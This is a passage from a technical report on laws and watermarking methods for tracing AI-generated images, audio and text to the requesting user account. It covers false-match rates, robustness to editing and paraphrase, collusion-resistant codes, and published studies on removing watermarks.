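Every provider must also offer a free public tool that checks whether its system made a file. The tool may not reveal personal information found in the content unless the person concerned has expressly agreed, after a warning that the information can't be retracted from copies already in circulation. But it must show "system provenance data", which the Act defines as data not reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user. It is unclear whether a request identifier qualifies, because the provider can link it to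 a user, but the public can't. Even if a provider hides the identifier in its tool, an investigator may be able to read it from the metadata with other software.

California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the group that wrote the EU's marking rules, who called them "aligned" with California's. That description is fair for marking and detection, but the two sets of rules differ on the identifier, which matters for tracing. Services that use the same manifest format worldwide may also put California's identifier into European pictures.

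The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extends the rules to freely downloadable models. From January 1, 2027, websites that host models may not knowingly offer one that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output. This may make unmarked models harder to find, but it doesn't stop someone running a model at home from disabling the marking.

India's rules cover realistic audio and visual content but not text. They require services to embed permanent metadata or another marker where technically feasible. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the marker points to the service's computer resource. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* says the marker is meant to identify "the computer resource used to generate or modify" the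 content, which could be misread as the user's own computer.

The amendments provide for disclosing a user's identity in particular cases, but they do not require every service to be able to trace every picture. Services must warn users that if they make prohibited content, such as intimate images of someone without their consent or deceptive fakes of real people, the service may identify them and tell the victim who they are. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* (2026) explains that a service that suspends an account should preserve evidence such as logs, and that it discloses a user's details, with due process, where other law requires it.

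China's rules go furthest. Its labelling measures require providers to put a content number in the file's metadata, which can identify the request if the provider stores it with the account. Users can ask for a copy without the visible AI label, but the provider must then keep logs, including information about who received it, for at least six months. Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities, for instance by phone or identity card number. Together, the two sets of rules require most of the records a provider would use to trace a content number to a named person, although the labelling measures do not themselves order such a trace.

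Chinese platforms that distribute generated content must also add their own name or code and a second content number to its metadata. The second number can lead to the account that posted the content.

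## Watermarks that carry a user number in images, audio and video

A screenshot of the councillor's picture lacks the manifest but looks almost the same. If the image service hid a number for the requesting account in the pixels, an investigator could ask the service to read that number from the screenshot. The number has to survive any changes made to the picture since, and the service has to tell it apart from those of perhaps 100 million other customers.

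### From registration to a name

Jiang and colleagues presented *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Images* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their scheme gives each customer a 64-bit *user code* at registration. To trace an image, the service decodes 64 bits from it and finds the user code that matches them best. The decoder returns 64 bits even from a photograph that no AI has touched, so the service names a user only if the best match reaches a threshold.

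In symbols, if D(C) is the string decoded from content C, wᵢ is the code of customer i, and BA is bitwise accuracy, then

named customer = the i with the largest BA(D(C), wᵢ), provided that BA(D(C), wᵢ) ≥ τ

The default threshold τ was 0.9. Since 0.9 × 64 = 57.6, a match needs at least 58 correct bits and tolerates up to six errors. If the string from the councillor's picture agrees with one customer's code in 61 places and with no other customer's in more than 45, the service names that customer. If the best score were 55, the service would treat the picture as generated elsewhere.

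### Why user codes should be unlike each other

Compression and cropping flip some of the bits. If two customers' codes differ in only eight places, four errors in those places produce a tie, and five make the wrong customer the closer match. Errors in the other 56 places lower both customers' scores equally, so they can't cause a mix-up between the two. In general, if every pair of codes differs in at least d places, the right customer's code remains the closest match as long as fewer than d/2 bits are wrong.

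Codes chosen at random can be very similar. Among 100,000 random codes, Jiang and colleagues found pairs that agreed in 56 of 64 bits. Because such pairs differ in only eight bits, four errors could confuse two customers, even though the threshold allows six.

They therefore choose each new code to overlap as little as possible with the existing ones. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best possible code, and an exact search took more than eight hours to select 16 codes. Their shortcut starts from a random string, finds the existing code closest to it, and flips one of the bits the two share. It repeats this up to eight times, backtracking when it gets stuck. If it still finds no code within the allowed overlap, it raises the limit by one bit and starts again. With 100,000 customers, no two codes agreed in more than 47 bits, so any picture with six or fewer wrong bits was certain to be closest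 to the right customer's code.

Choosing a code took 24 milliseconds on average. By their analysis, the time grows in proportion to the number of customers, so the hundred-millionth registration would take about 48 seconds on the same machine. A large provider might prefer a ready-made error-correcting code. One textbook example, an extended BCH code, has about a billion 64-bit strings, any two of which differ in at least 14 places.

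### Three places to put the mark

Most image generators that researchers have tried to watermark are diffusion models. These start from random noise, usually in a compressed form of the picture, and remove it over a few dozen steps. A decoder then turns the compressed result into pixels. Developers can add a mark to the finished pixels, the decoder, or the starting noise.

Google marks finished pictures. For this approach, developers train the watermark's encoder and decoder together. In each round the encoder hides a random message c in a picture x, the training software applies a random change t such as compression or cropping, and the decoder reads the message back. Training then adjusts both programs to

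minimise the average error between decode(t(encode(x, c))) and c,

while keeping the difference between x and encode(x, c) below a set limit

A longer message is harder to recover under the same limit, so developers must trade length against robustness and invisibility. Gowal and colleagues chose this method because one mark has to cover every image model Google runs now or builds later, but it always alters the picture. They had particular trouble with black-and-white images, simple logos and slow gradients, where small changes are easiest to see.

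Modifying a model's decoder to add the watermark avoids a separate marking step. Stable Signature retrains the decoder so that everything it produces carries the same message. This suits a company that wants to mark its model's output, but giving each customer a different message would require a separate copy of the decoder for each. Later designs feed the message in as an extra input, so one decoder can serve all customers.

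A mark in the starting noise affects the picture from the first step. TreeRing puts a ring-shaped pattern into the noise, while PRC uses a cryptographic code that looks like ordinary noise and can hold up to 2,500 bits, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated images have a problem of credibility, not creativity*. To read the mark, the service has to run the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise. *CLaW* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) timed several of these methods at between 1.6 and 6.8 seconds per picture, depending on the method and the image model. That is acceptable for a police request but slow for a platform that wants to check every upload.

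Noise-based marks can also survive many kinds of edits but fail under others. In the same tests, one called Gaussian Shading was detected perfectly after compression, blurring and five other changes, but failed completely after cropping and resizing. Song and colleagues' own method adds the mark during the last tenth of the noise-removal steps. Partway through, it checks how well the decoder can read the message and strengthens the mark if necessary. Reading the mark takes about a hundredth of a second.

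### What services already use

Jiang and colleagues list OpenAI's DALL-E, Google's SynthID, Microsoft's Bing and Stable Diffusion as services that use watermarks. They say that each applies the same mark to everything it generates, so an investigator can learn from the mark only which service generated a picture. They name no service that gives each customer a different mark, but the announcements they cite date from 2022 and 2023.

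Gowal and colleagues explain that Google's SynthID-Image treats detecting a watermark and reading a message from it as separate tasks, and that the message lets Google serve "different generative models, users and deployment scenarios". Google also offers a version of the system to partner companies, so a message might identify a model or a partner. The message could include an account number, but this doesn't establish that a picture made in Gemini, Google's consumer AI service, contains one.

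An investigator with the councillor's picture should therefore expect a watermark to confirm which service generated it, and should ask whether the watermark also carries a message. If it does, the message may identify the request rather than the account.

### What Jiang and colleagues measured, and what they calculated

Their tests used up to one million simulated customers. In the main experiment, with 100,000, they put each customer's code into 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E 2. When the pictures were unaltered, the service correctly traced more than 94% of each customer's pictures, and it fell below 98% for fewer than one customer in a thousand. Accuracy stayed high under JPEG compression until the quality setting dropped below about 40, at which point the pictures looked noticeably worse. If investigators know that several pictures came from the same customer,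 they can trace each one and take a majority vote, which raised average accuracy from 99.8% to 100%.

These pictures were 128 by 128 pixels, far smaller than those a commercial service delivers. Bigger pictures have more room for a mark, so results at full size could be better.

The figure for 100 million customers comes from a calculation. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the decoder reads each bit correctly 99% of the time, that errors in different bits are independent, and that no two codes agree in more than 80% of their bits. Under these assumptions, the service would trace at least 99.99% of pictures to the right customer.

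The 80% condition is realistic, since the BCH code meets it. The 99% condition is less dependable because it describes unaltered pictures. Under the same calculation, the service could match up to 6% of unmarked content to some customer. The true rate is probably much lower, but 6% would be far too high if each match could start a criminal investigation.

### How often unmarked content matches somebody

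Suppose the councillor's picture turns out to be a genuine photograph with no watermark. The decoder returns 64 meaningless bits. Assume that each one behaves like the toss of a fair coin and that no toss affects another. The chance that the string comes within six bits of one particular customer's code is the number of strings that close to it, divided by the number of all possible strings:

[C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,6)] / 2⁶⁴ = 83,278,001 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹²

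Here C(64,j) is the number of ways to choose which j bits are wrong. With 100 million customers, the chance of matching at least one of them is at most

100,000,000 × 4.5 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 0.00045

or 0.045%. It is "at most" because the sum counts a string twice if it lies close to two customers' codes. If the service tolerates eight wrong bits, about five billion strings count as close to each code, and the chance rises to 2.8%. Two extra bits of tolerance make a false match about 60 times as likely.

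Tolerating some wrong bits means a damaged picture can still match. The table shows the share of marked pictures that would still reach the threshold, assuming damage flips each bit independently.

| Share of bits that damage flips | Traced with 6 wrong bits allowed | Traced with 8 wrong bits allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 54% | 81% |
| 20% | 2% | 8% |
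| *Chance that unmarked content matches one of 100 million customers* | *up to 0.045%* | *up to 2.8%* |

Under the stricter rule, even a decoder that reads 90% of the bits correctly would fail to trace nearly half of the pictures.

A 0.045% chance of a false match is low when the police submit one picture, but a platform that checked a million unmarked pictures could get about 450 false matches. The chance is higher with request identifiers if the service accepts near-matches, because it has to compare the string with every request it has ever handled. With ten billion 64-bit identifiers and six wrong bits allowed, the chance is up to 4.5% for each picture. The earlier figure of one in two billion applied only to exact matches.

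### When the bits are not coin tosses

Real decoders don't return perfectly random bits. Jiang and colleagues found that some positions came out as 1, or as 0, more than half the time. Their 6% figure allows for this by assuming that every bit could match every customer's code 55% of the time instead of 50%. With the same threshold and number of customers, this change raises the limit from 0.045% to 6%. This limit is pessimistic because a decoder that favours 1 makes matches more likely for codes with many 1s but less likely for codes with many 0s.

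False matches on different images may also not be independent. If the decoder returns nearly the same string for every plain white page with a logo on it, a customer whose code is close to that string will be wrongly matched to such pages repeatedly. Assigning codes at random gives every customer the same small risk of getting such a code, but it doesn't protect a customer who gets one.

Measuring a decoder's false alarm rate requires running it on a great many unmarked pictures and counting the false alarms. Gowal and colleagues insist on this test and warn that papers that derive very low rates from assumptions about the decoder have proved misleading. Jiang and colleagues measured a rate near zero, but they used only 1,000 pictures, too few to detect a rate of 0.045%.

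Song and colleagues used a larger test, with one million registered customers and 48-bit codes. They ran their decoder on 6,000 unmarked images, some photographed and some generated. When they required 44 matching bits, 0.05% of these images matched a customer, and the decoder traced 98.5% of marked images correctly. Requiring 45 bits cut false matches to 0.01% and correct traces to 97.3%. If each decoded bit were a coin toss, at most 0.076% and 0.007% of unmarked images would match, so the simple calculation is reasonably accurate here. But 0.05% of 6,000 is three images, and a service with 100 times as many customers would need a far bigger test before it could rely on rates this low.

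### Damage costs more than customers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEMARK*, use a formula from information theory to estimate whether a damaged watermark still holds enough information to single out one customer. They call the result the capacity margin:

M = k[1 − H(p)] − log₂ N

Here k is the number of bits in the watermark, p is the share of them that come out wrong, and N is the number of customers. The term log₂ N is the number of bits needed to give each customer a different number. H(p) is the information lost per bit,

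H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when the decoder makes no errors and 1 when half the bits are wrong, since the result is then pure chance.

Take a 100-bit watermark and a billion customers, so that log₂ N is about 29.9. With 10% of bits wrong, H is 0.469, and

M = 100 × 0.531 − 29.9 ≈ +23 bits

With 20% wrong, H is 0.722, and

M = 100 × 0.278 − 29.9 ≈ −2 bits

The picture in the first case contains more information than is needed to identify one customer, but in the second case too little remains to do so reliably, no matter how good the matching program is.

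Doubling the error rate used up 25 bits, whereas multiplying the number of customers by ten uses only 3.3. A provider that wants traceable pictures therefore gains more from a watermark that survives damage than from dividing its customers into smaller groups.

The margin is smaller when somebody photographs a screen, as a blackmail victim might. Song and colleagues' decoder read 99% of bits correctly from screenshots but only 84% from phone photographs of a screen. With their 48-bit codes and a million customers, the margin for photographs is about −2 bits. A service that allowed four wrong bits would trace only about one such photograph in ten.

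A positive margin doesn't guarantee successful tracing. The formula assumes that errors strike each bit independently, but real damage often affects neighbouring parts of a picture together. Wu and colleagues therefore present the margin as a diagnostic. The margin also reflects the best any set of codes could do, and a service that sets a strict threshold to protect innocent customers will trace fewer pictures than it allows.

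### When an AI editor redraws the picture

Someone who has generated the councillor's picture might ask a second AI service to make the envelope thicker. That service may rebuild the whole image, including areas that look unchanged, and so damage the first service's watermark even though nobody meant to.

Wu and colleagues tested how well existing watermarks and their own system, TRACEMARK, survive editing. They gave each of 100 simulated customers a different code, marked pictures of faces, dogs and birds, and applied 90 kinds of edit with two editors. The table gives the share of edited pictures that each watermark traced to the right customer.

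| Watermark | After InstructPix2Pix | After SDXL-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| TrustMark | 49.5% | 0.9% |
| RoSteALS | 97.5% | 24.9% |
| VINE-R | 52.9% | 92.2% |
| Robust-Wide | 91.7% | 64.8% |
| TRACEMARK | 86.6% | 43.0% |

With 100 customers, guessing would be right 1% of the time, which is how well TrustMark did after SDXL-Turbo.

The two editors changed the pictures by almost the same amount, so the size of the edit can't explain the contrast. RoSteALS hides its message with a network from the same family as the one underlying InstructPix2Pix, and VINE-R is built on SDXL-Turbo. Each watermark did best with the editor related to it. This suggests that a watermark survives when the editor represents pictures in a similar way, although the comparison doesn't prove it. A watermark's test results may therefore not apply to the editor used in the case an investigator is working on.

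TRACEMARK addresses this by including an editor in training. The encoder marks a picture, InstructPix2Pix edits it, and a detector identifies the customer from the result. After each mistake, training adjusts the encoder and the detector but leaves the editor unchanged. The detector turns the edited picture into a vector, instead of reading bits from it, and names the customer whose stored reference vector points in the most similar direction.

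In a controlled comparison on three edits, including the editor in training raised accuracy after InstructPix2Pix from 42% to 92%. A version that used ordinary 100-bit codes also improved, from 41% to 76%, so most of the benefit comes from the training rather than the reference vectors.

With 500 customers, TRACEMARK reached an average accuracy of 87.5% across four edits to faces, such as adding glasses or making the hair red. Several conditions limit what that figure says about a real service:

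- The test pictures came from the same pool the researchers had used for training. Accuracy on new pictures could be lower.
- Each model covers one editing instruction, one kind of picture and one list of customers. When Wu and colleagues tried trained models on other instructions, accuracy averaged 63.5% and ranged from 12% to 97.5%.
- Adding a customer means training again. A model for 100 customers took about four and a half hours on six high-end processors.
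- The system always names a registered customer, even when the picture has no watermark. A service would need to add a rule for rejecting such pictures.

Picture size may matter more than any of this. The comparison of TRACEMARK with other systems mostly used pictures 256 pixels wide. In a smaller test on four edits, the researchers ran VINE-R and Robust-Wide at 512 pixels, the size they were designed for. Across three editing set-ups that TRACEMARK had not trained on, average accuracy rose from 6% to 99.7% for VINE-R and from 17% to 98% for Robust-Wide. Some of the gain came from the edits changing the larger pictures less. Still, the result suggests that existing watermarks may survive editing much better at the sizes people normally share than the table's low figures imply.

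### Video and sound

A service can repeat a message many times within a video. RivaGAN, a video watermark from 2019, uses a neural network to hide a string of bits and read it back. Song and colleagues tested it on still images with one million simulated customers. RivaGAN traced 98.7% of unaltered pictures from one image model and 85.7% after common changes, compared with 99.8% and 96.5% for their own method.

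Hiding the same code in every frame of a video helps the code survive damage. Suppose compression flips each bit in 20% of frames. A still picture with a 64-bit code would be almost untraceable after that much damage. In a video, if the decoder takes a majority vote over 25 frames, or about one second, the chance that a given bit comes out wrong falls to about 0.04%, assuming that errors in different frames are unrelated. Compression tends to damage similar frames in similar ways, so the real gain is smaller. Repetition also can't recover the part of the picture that a crop removes from every frame.

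Video and sound are also easier to mark without delaying the customer. Gowal and colleagues note that a service can do most of the marking while it is still generating the rest of the file, but can add this kind of mark to a picture only once the picture is complete.

Speech watermarks may have less room for a message. AudioSeal, which researchers at Meta released in 2024, can show which parts of a recording carry its mark, so it can pick out a few cloned sentences in an otherwise genuine call. Its message is 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 numbers. If a voice service with 100 million customers shared these out evenly, a perfectly read message would still point to about 1,500 accounts. The service could spread a longer number over consecutive stretches of speech, but a short clip might contain only part of it. The service could also search those accounts' logs for the words in the recording.

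## Watermarks that carry a user number in text and code

Text copied out of a chat window loses its metadata, so only a mark in the wording can remain. Suppose the councillor also receives a blackmail letter written with a chatbot. A watermark can identify the account that requested the letter only if the service hid a user number in its choice of words and enough of those words remain.

### Steering the next word

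A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software randomly draws one according to those probabilities. A common watermark, the green list, biases this draw. The service feeds its secret key and the last few tokens into a program that splits the vocabulary into green and red tokens. Without the key, the split looks random. The software then multiplies the probability of each green token by e^δ, where δ sets the strength of the watermark, and rescales all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1.

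Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "money" or "cash", and only "cash" is green. With δ = 2, the chance of "cash" rises to 88%. The split changes at every token, so the service doesn't always favour the same words. To check a text later, the service recomputes the splits and counts the green tokens. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-2, a small older model, with a quarter of the vocabulary green. Marked text was 62% green under the right key and 25% green under a wrong one.

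A watermark that always favours green tokens is zero-bit, meaning it carries no user number. In a simple design that does carry one, the preceding tokens determine both the colour of each candidate token and which bit of the user number to encode. The service favours green if that bit is 1 and red if it is 0. Each token counts as a vote on one bit, and the detector takes the majority for each bit. But 200 tokens give a 32-bit number only about six votes per bit, and a single wrong bit makes the whole number wrong.

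Researchers have found ways to recover more information from each token. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) splits the vocabulary separately for every bit and favours tokens that agree with most of the message, so that each token votes on all the bits. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) spreads several bits over each token, adds an error-correcting code, and counts a vote of 100 to 0 as stronger evidence than one of 100 to 99. It recovered 89.8% of 32-bit messages from 200 tokens, compared with 20.8% for the method it builds on. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) looks for the closest entry in a secret codebook and reports near-perfect recovery of 16 to 24 bits from 200 tokens, but a codebook for 30-bit numbers would need about a billion entries.

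### Why text has so little room

A picture has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and a service can change each one slightly without anybody noticing. In text, the service has to change a whole word, and only where another would fit.

Often only one word fits. If the model is 99% sure that the next word is "Paris" and a green alternative has the other 1%, a bias of δ = 2 produces the alternative only 7% of the time, and the answer is then probably wrong. Factual answers contain many such places, and so does code, where the programming language determines the punctuation and a variable's name has to be the same each time. Recited text leaves no choice of words. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, point out that a detector should find no mark in the Gettysburg Address, so it can't find one when a chatbot recites the speech correctly.

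*Entropy* measures this freedom. A choice between two equally likely words has one bit of entropy, and a forced choice has none. Li and colleagues proved that, for marks that leave the model's word probabilities intact, the shortest text that can identify one of N accounts is roughly

tokens needed ≈ log₂ N / entropy per token

Three small models had measured values of 3.4 to 5.5 bits per token, and the models that predicted text better had lower values. A 30-bit number, enough for about a billion accounts, would therefore need at least six to nine tokens, plus a few more to keep false matches rare. This minimum assumes that nobody has edited the text and that the decoder has the model's exact probabilities.

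Practical methods recover far less. A rate of 0.2 bits per word is close to the best results below, and at that rate the letter needs

30 bits / 0.2 bits per word = 150 words

If a factual answer or a program offered a quarter of that freedom, the same number would take 600 words.

A short message, such as a two-line threat, could be traced to the service that wrote it but not to the account that requested it. In Li and colleagues' GPT-2 test, detecting the green-list mark took about 28 tokens, however many accounts there were. Picking the right account out of 268 million half the time took 61 tokens, and each doubling of the number of accounts added 2.3 tokens to the length needed.

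### PURA, step by step

The green list changes how often the model uses each word, which can make the text worse and the mark easier to spot. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PURA*, hide a number without changing the probabilities. To write the letter, their program does the following:

1. It splits the user number into three or four blocks and adds a parity bit to each, which records whether the block has an odd or even number of 1s.
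2. Before each token, it measures the entropy of the model's choice. An open choice carries up to three bits, and a nearly forced one carries none.
3. From the secret key and the last two tokens, it computes which bits of the number to use and a starting point U between 0 and 1.
4. It treats the range from 0 to 1 as a circle and divides it into K equal sectors, one for each value those bits could have. If their actual value belongs to sector S, counting from 0, the program moves to the point A = U + (S + ½)/K, continuing from 0 if it passes 1.
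5. It lays the vocabulary around the circle in a secret order, gives each token an arc as long as its probability, and writes the token whose arc contains A.

Suppose the program is hiding one bit, so K = 2, and U is 0.10. The arc for "money" runs from 0 to 0.4, "cash" from 0.4 to 0.7, and "payment" from 0.7 to 1. If the bit is 0, A is 0.35 and the program writes "money". If it is 1, A is 0.85 and the program writes "payment". To anyone without the key, U and A are each equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, so each word comes up exactly as often as it would without the watermark. When Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell marked text from unmarked, it was right 50.2% of the time, about as good as guessing.

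To read the number, the service runs a language model over the letter to rebuild the arcs and uses the key to recompute each U. It then works out which value of the bit best explains the word on the page. In the example, "payment" points firmly to 1. "Money" points to 0 with a little less certainty, because part of its arc lies closer to the other point. The program turns each such clue into a score,

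score = log [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the estimated chance that the bit is 1, and adds up all the scores for that bit. Scores of 0.4, 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6 add up to 1.6, so the bit reads as 1. If a block fails its parity check, the program flips the bit whose total is closest to zero. It also labels the sectors so that neighbours differ in only one bit, which limits the harm when a clue points to the sector next door.

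The table shows how often the program recovered the full user number from 200 unedited tokens, or about 150 English words. The last column shows the results for a reader that used a smaller model from the same family (3 billion parameters instead of 8 billion).

| Length of number | Accounts it can cover | Read with the original model | Read with a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 99.8% | 99.1% |
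| 18 bits | 262,144 | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| 24 bits | 17 million | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| 36 bits | 69 billion | 97.2% | 91.7% |

Reading a text takes about 0.05 seconds with the smaller model. Among the earlier methods that also preserve the model's probabilities, the best one tested at 36 bits recovered 28.9% of the numbers.

### Choosing among finished sentences

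PURA needs access to the model's probabilities, which a company that rents a model from another company through an API may not have. *SAEMARK* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and chooses among its outputs. The program requests up to 50 versions of the next sentence and scores each by how much it concentrates on a few features of meaning. The account's key sets a target score for each sentence, and the program keeps the version that comes closest. If each version has a one-in-eleven chance of being close enough, the chance that at least one will do is about 99% with 50 versions and about 61% with ten.

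To trace a text, the program compares its sentences with the targets of every candidate account. It picked the right account more than 90% of the time among 1,024 users and 75% of the time among 8,192. Yu and colleagues held the text length fixed, so longer texts should support more users. Still, a large service has hundreds of millions of accounts, far more than they tested.

They also tested code, choosing among versions of a function instead of versions of a sentence. They checked only whether a text carried the mark. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, the detector found the mark in 99.8% of English texts but only 50.2% of Python programs. The nine other watermarks in the comparison did worse on Python, including one designed for code, which was detected in 45.9% of programs. Reading a user number from a program should be harder still, and programmers routinely rename variables and restructure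 what a chatbot gives them.

### Rewriting, translation and mixing

In most text watermarks, the clue each token should carry depends on the tokens before it. In PURA, changing one word damages the clue at that word and at the next two. Guo and colleagues measured the effect on 18-bit numbers in 200-token texts, with the parity repair turned off. After random swaps of 10% of the tokens, 78% of the clues still matched the key, and the program recovered the whole number in 84.8% of texts. After a paraphrase by DIPPER, the 2023 program that Krishna and colleagues used in their search test, 40% of the clues matched and recovery fell to 37.8%. Four methods designed to defeat watermarks cut recovery to between 8.7% and 22.7%. A search of stored outputs withstands DIPPER far better, but works only while the provider still has the log.

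The program read the number more accurately in longer texts. Against the most damaging of the four methods, it read 78.2% of bits correctly at 200 tokens and 98.3% at 5,000. If errors in different bits were independent, the program would recover the whole 18-bit number about 73% of the time at 98.3% accuracy. But 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words, much longer than most blackmail letters.

Gloaguen and colleagues got much worse results from seven other methods, including their own. They hid 32-bit numbers in texts of 250 to 350 tokens. Changing 10% of the words left almost none of the numbers fully recoverable. After a paraphrase by GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model, every method recovered between 49.8% and 50.9% of the bits correctly, no better than chance.

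Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test PURA, and they used a different set-up. Guo and colleagues sampled from all the words the model could produce. Gloaguen and colleagues used a model trained to follow instructions and restricted it to its likelier words, which leaves less room for a watermark. People usually use models set up this way, so PURA may work less well in a real chatbot than Guo and colleagues' results suggest.

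Translation should do even more damage, because it replaces nearly every token and so removes the clues that PURA uses. Somebody could ask for the letter in French and have another service translate it into English. The translation scores in Guo and colleagues' paper measure how well a marked model translates, not whether the mark survives translation. SAEMark might do better in principle, since its statistic depends on features of meaning that can be shared between languages, but its 99.2% detection score on Chinese is for text originally written in Chinese.

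Mixing in human writing dilutes the mark. Guo and colleagues combined marked and unmarked text at a ratio of 0.3 and also tried shuffling sentences, among other edits. Even with 36-bit numbers, the program read more than 85% of the bits correctly in every case. But 85% is about 31 bits out of 36, and if account numbers are random, about 6,500 accounts in a billion would match that well by chance. The result is much more useful if the police already have five suspects, because the chance that any of four innocent suspects would match as well is about 1 in 39,000.

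### People who pool their outputs

Several people can each request a letter and combine the best sentences. Suppose two people with the account numbers 0011 and 0101 do this. The combined letter keeps the first and last bits, which their numbers share, but each of the middle two can come out as 0 or 1. If both come out as 1, the decoder reads 0111, which may be the number of someone who wasn't involved.

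Film distributors face the same problem when they send out advance copies. A distributor can give each reviewer's copy a different codeword, with one letter hidden in each scene. Reviewers who splice their copies together can choose between letters only in the scenes where their copies differ. *Fingerprinting codes* use codewords long enough that the spliced copy still resembles at least one of the colluders' copies more than it resembles any innocent reviewer's copy. If the number of colluders stays within a set limit, the distributor can identify at least one of them without accusing anyone innocent, except with negligible probability. The distributor can't always identify all of them, because the group could release just one member's copy.

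Cohen and colleagues carry this over to text. Their scheme has two secret keys for each position in the codeword, one for 0 and one for 1. As the model writes, the scheme picks a random position for each passage and marks the passage with the key that matches the account's bit at that position. The watermark reader tries all the keys and pieces together as much of the codeword as it can. The passages may come from different conversations, so the guarantee also covers one person who asks many times and combines the answers. Earlier proofs did not cover this case. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a romance scam, in which a bot sends its victim many messages.

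This protection takes a lot of text. The length of a standard fingerprinting code, by the formula they quote, is

100 × c² × ln N × λ bits

where c is the number of colluders, N is the number of accounts, and λ is a safety factor that makes errors rarer as it grows. For two colluders among 100 million accounts, this comes to about 7,400 bits even with λ = 1. At 0.2 bits per word, that is 37,000 words, or half a novel. Doubling the number of colluders quadruples the length. Cohen and colleagues mention a code that appears to be much more efficient, but a one-page letter by three people is probably still out of reach.

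Their result is also a mathematical proof, not a test on a working service. It assumes a watermark that nobody can detect without the key. For weaker watermarks, they could prove the guarantee only if the final text contains nearly everything the model wrote for the group.

### Letters that no chatbot wrote

The blackmailer may have written the letter without AI, but most text decoders, like those for images, return a number whether or not the text is marked. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore criticise earlier studies for testing their decoders only on marked text. Error correction can make such false readings more likely. *CORE-BREW* (2026) notes that a decoder that accepts the nearest valid message may decode unmarked text as a valid message.

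A service can guard against this by adding check bits that must agree with the rest of the message. With 20 check bits, only about one unmarked letter in a million would pass. But the message grows from 30 bits to 50, so at 0.2 bits per word the letter has to be 250 words long instead of 150. Guo and colleagues advise against punishing anyone based on a watermark alone.

### What text services do today

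No major text service is publicly known to hide an account number in its answers, so an investigator trying to find which account requested a text will probably have to rely on the provider's log. Gloaguen and colleagues write that companies already use text watermarks commercially, but they name no service that marks individual users. Yu and colleagues classify the text version of SynthID as a scheme that shows only whether a text carries the mark. According to Cohen and colleagues, OpenAI had a working prototype of a watermark for ChatGPT's text by 2022.

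## Removed, copied and forged marks

Someone who wants to defeat a trace can remove the mark from a picture, which causes a missed attribution, or put another customer's mark on it, which can cause a false attribution.

### How image marks come off

In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how eight image marks that carry a message held up under several kinds of treatment, using 100 pictures for each mark. In *regeneration*, another model rebuilds the picture with new pixels but keeps it looking much the same. The quality score combines several standard measures, and higher is better.

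| Treatment | Bits read correctly, average of the eight marks | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | – |
| Ordinary processing, such as compression or blur | 90–95% | – |
| Simple regeneration, two methods | 79–80% | 3.4–3.8 |
| Six stronger attacks | 53–65% | 1.6–3.9 |

Simple regeneration damages some marks far more than others. After either method, the decoder still read at least 98% of Gaussian Shading's bits, but only 49% to 63% of Stable Signature's. A decoder that guesses gets 50% of bits right. At the average accuracy across marks, almost every trace would fail. Even with 80% of bits read correctly, a service with 64-bit codes that tolerates six errors traces only about 2% of pictures.

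Under the stronger attacks, most marks fell close to chance. Some of these attacks visibly damage the picture. One left 57.5% of the bits readable but scored only 1.6 for quality. Cao and colleagues' own attack left 53.1% readable and scored 3.9 for quality, better than either kind of simple regeneration, so an attacker can now make a picture untraceable and still keep it clean.

They also tried the attacks on 20 pictures carrying Google's SynthID mark. One of the simple regeneration methods never removed the mark, but every other attack removed it from all 20 pictures. A result of 20 out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate as low as 86%. They checked for the mark with Google's Gemini app, which reports only whether it is present, so the test doesn't show what happened to any message the mark carried.

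A public competition in 2024 gave similar results. Ding, An and colleagues report in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* that 298 teams tried to remove image watermarks without spoiling the pictures. On average, the five best teams in each of the two tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of the images while keeping the visual quality high. The teams were skilled and competing for a prize, and their results don't show how many offenders would go to the trouble. But removal may get easier. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) points out that regeneration becomes more effective as image models improve, even if the user makes no extra effort.

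### Editing without trying to remove anything

Many people who edit a generated picture with AI are not trying to remove its watermark. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) tested eight marks against five AI editors that follow written instructions, for example to swap an object or replace the background. Detectors still found seven of the marks in 98.6% to 100% of the edited pictures, but they found Tree-Ring, an early mark in the starting noise, in 63% to 80%.

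When Lee and Cho then compressed, blurred or otherwise altered the edited pictures, detection of Tree-Ring fell to between 36% and 47%, while four of the other marks stayed above 99%. After five edits in a row, the detector found Tree-Ring in only 6% of pictures but found five other marks in all of them.

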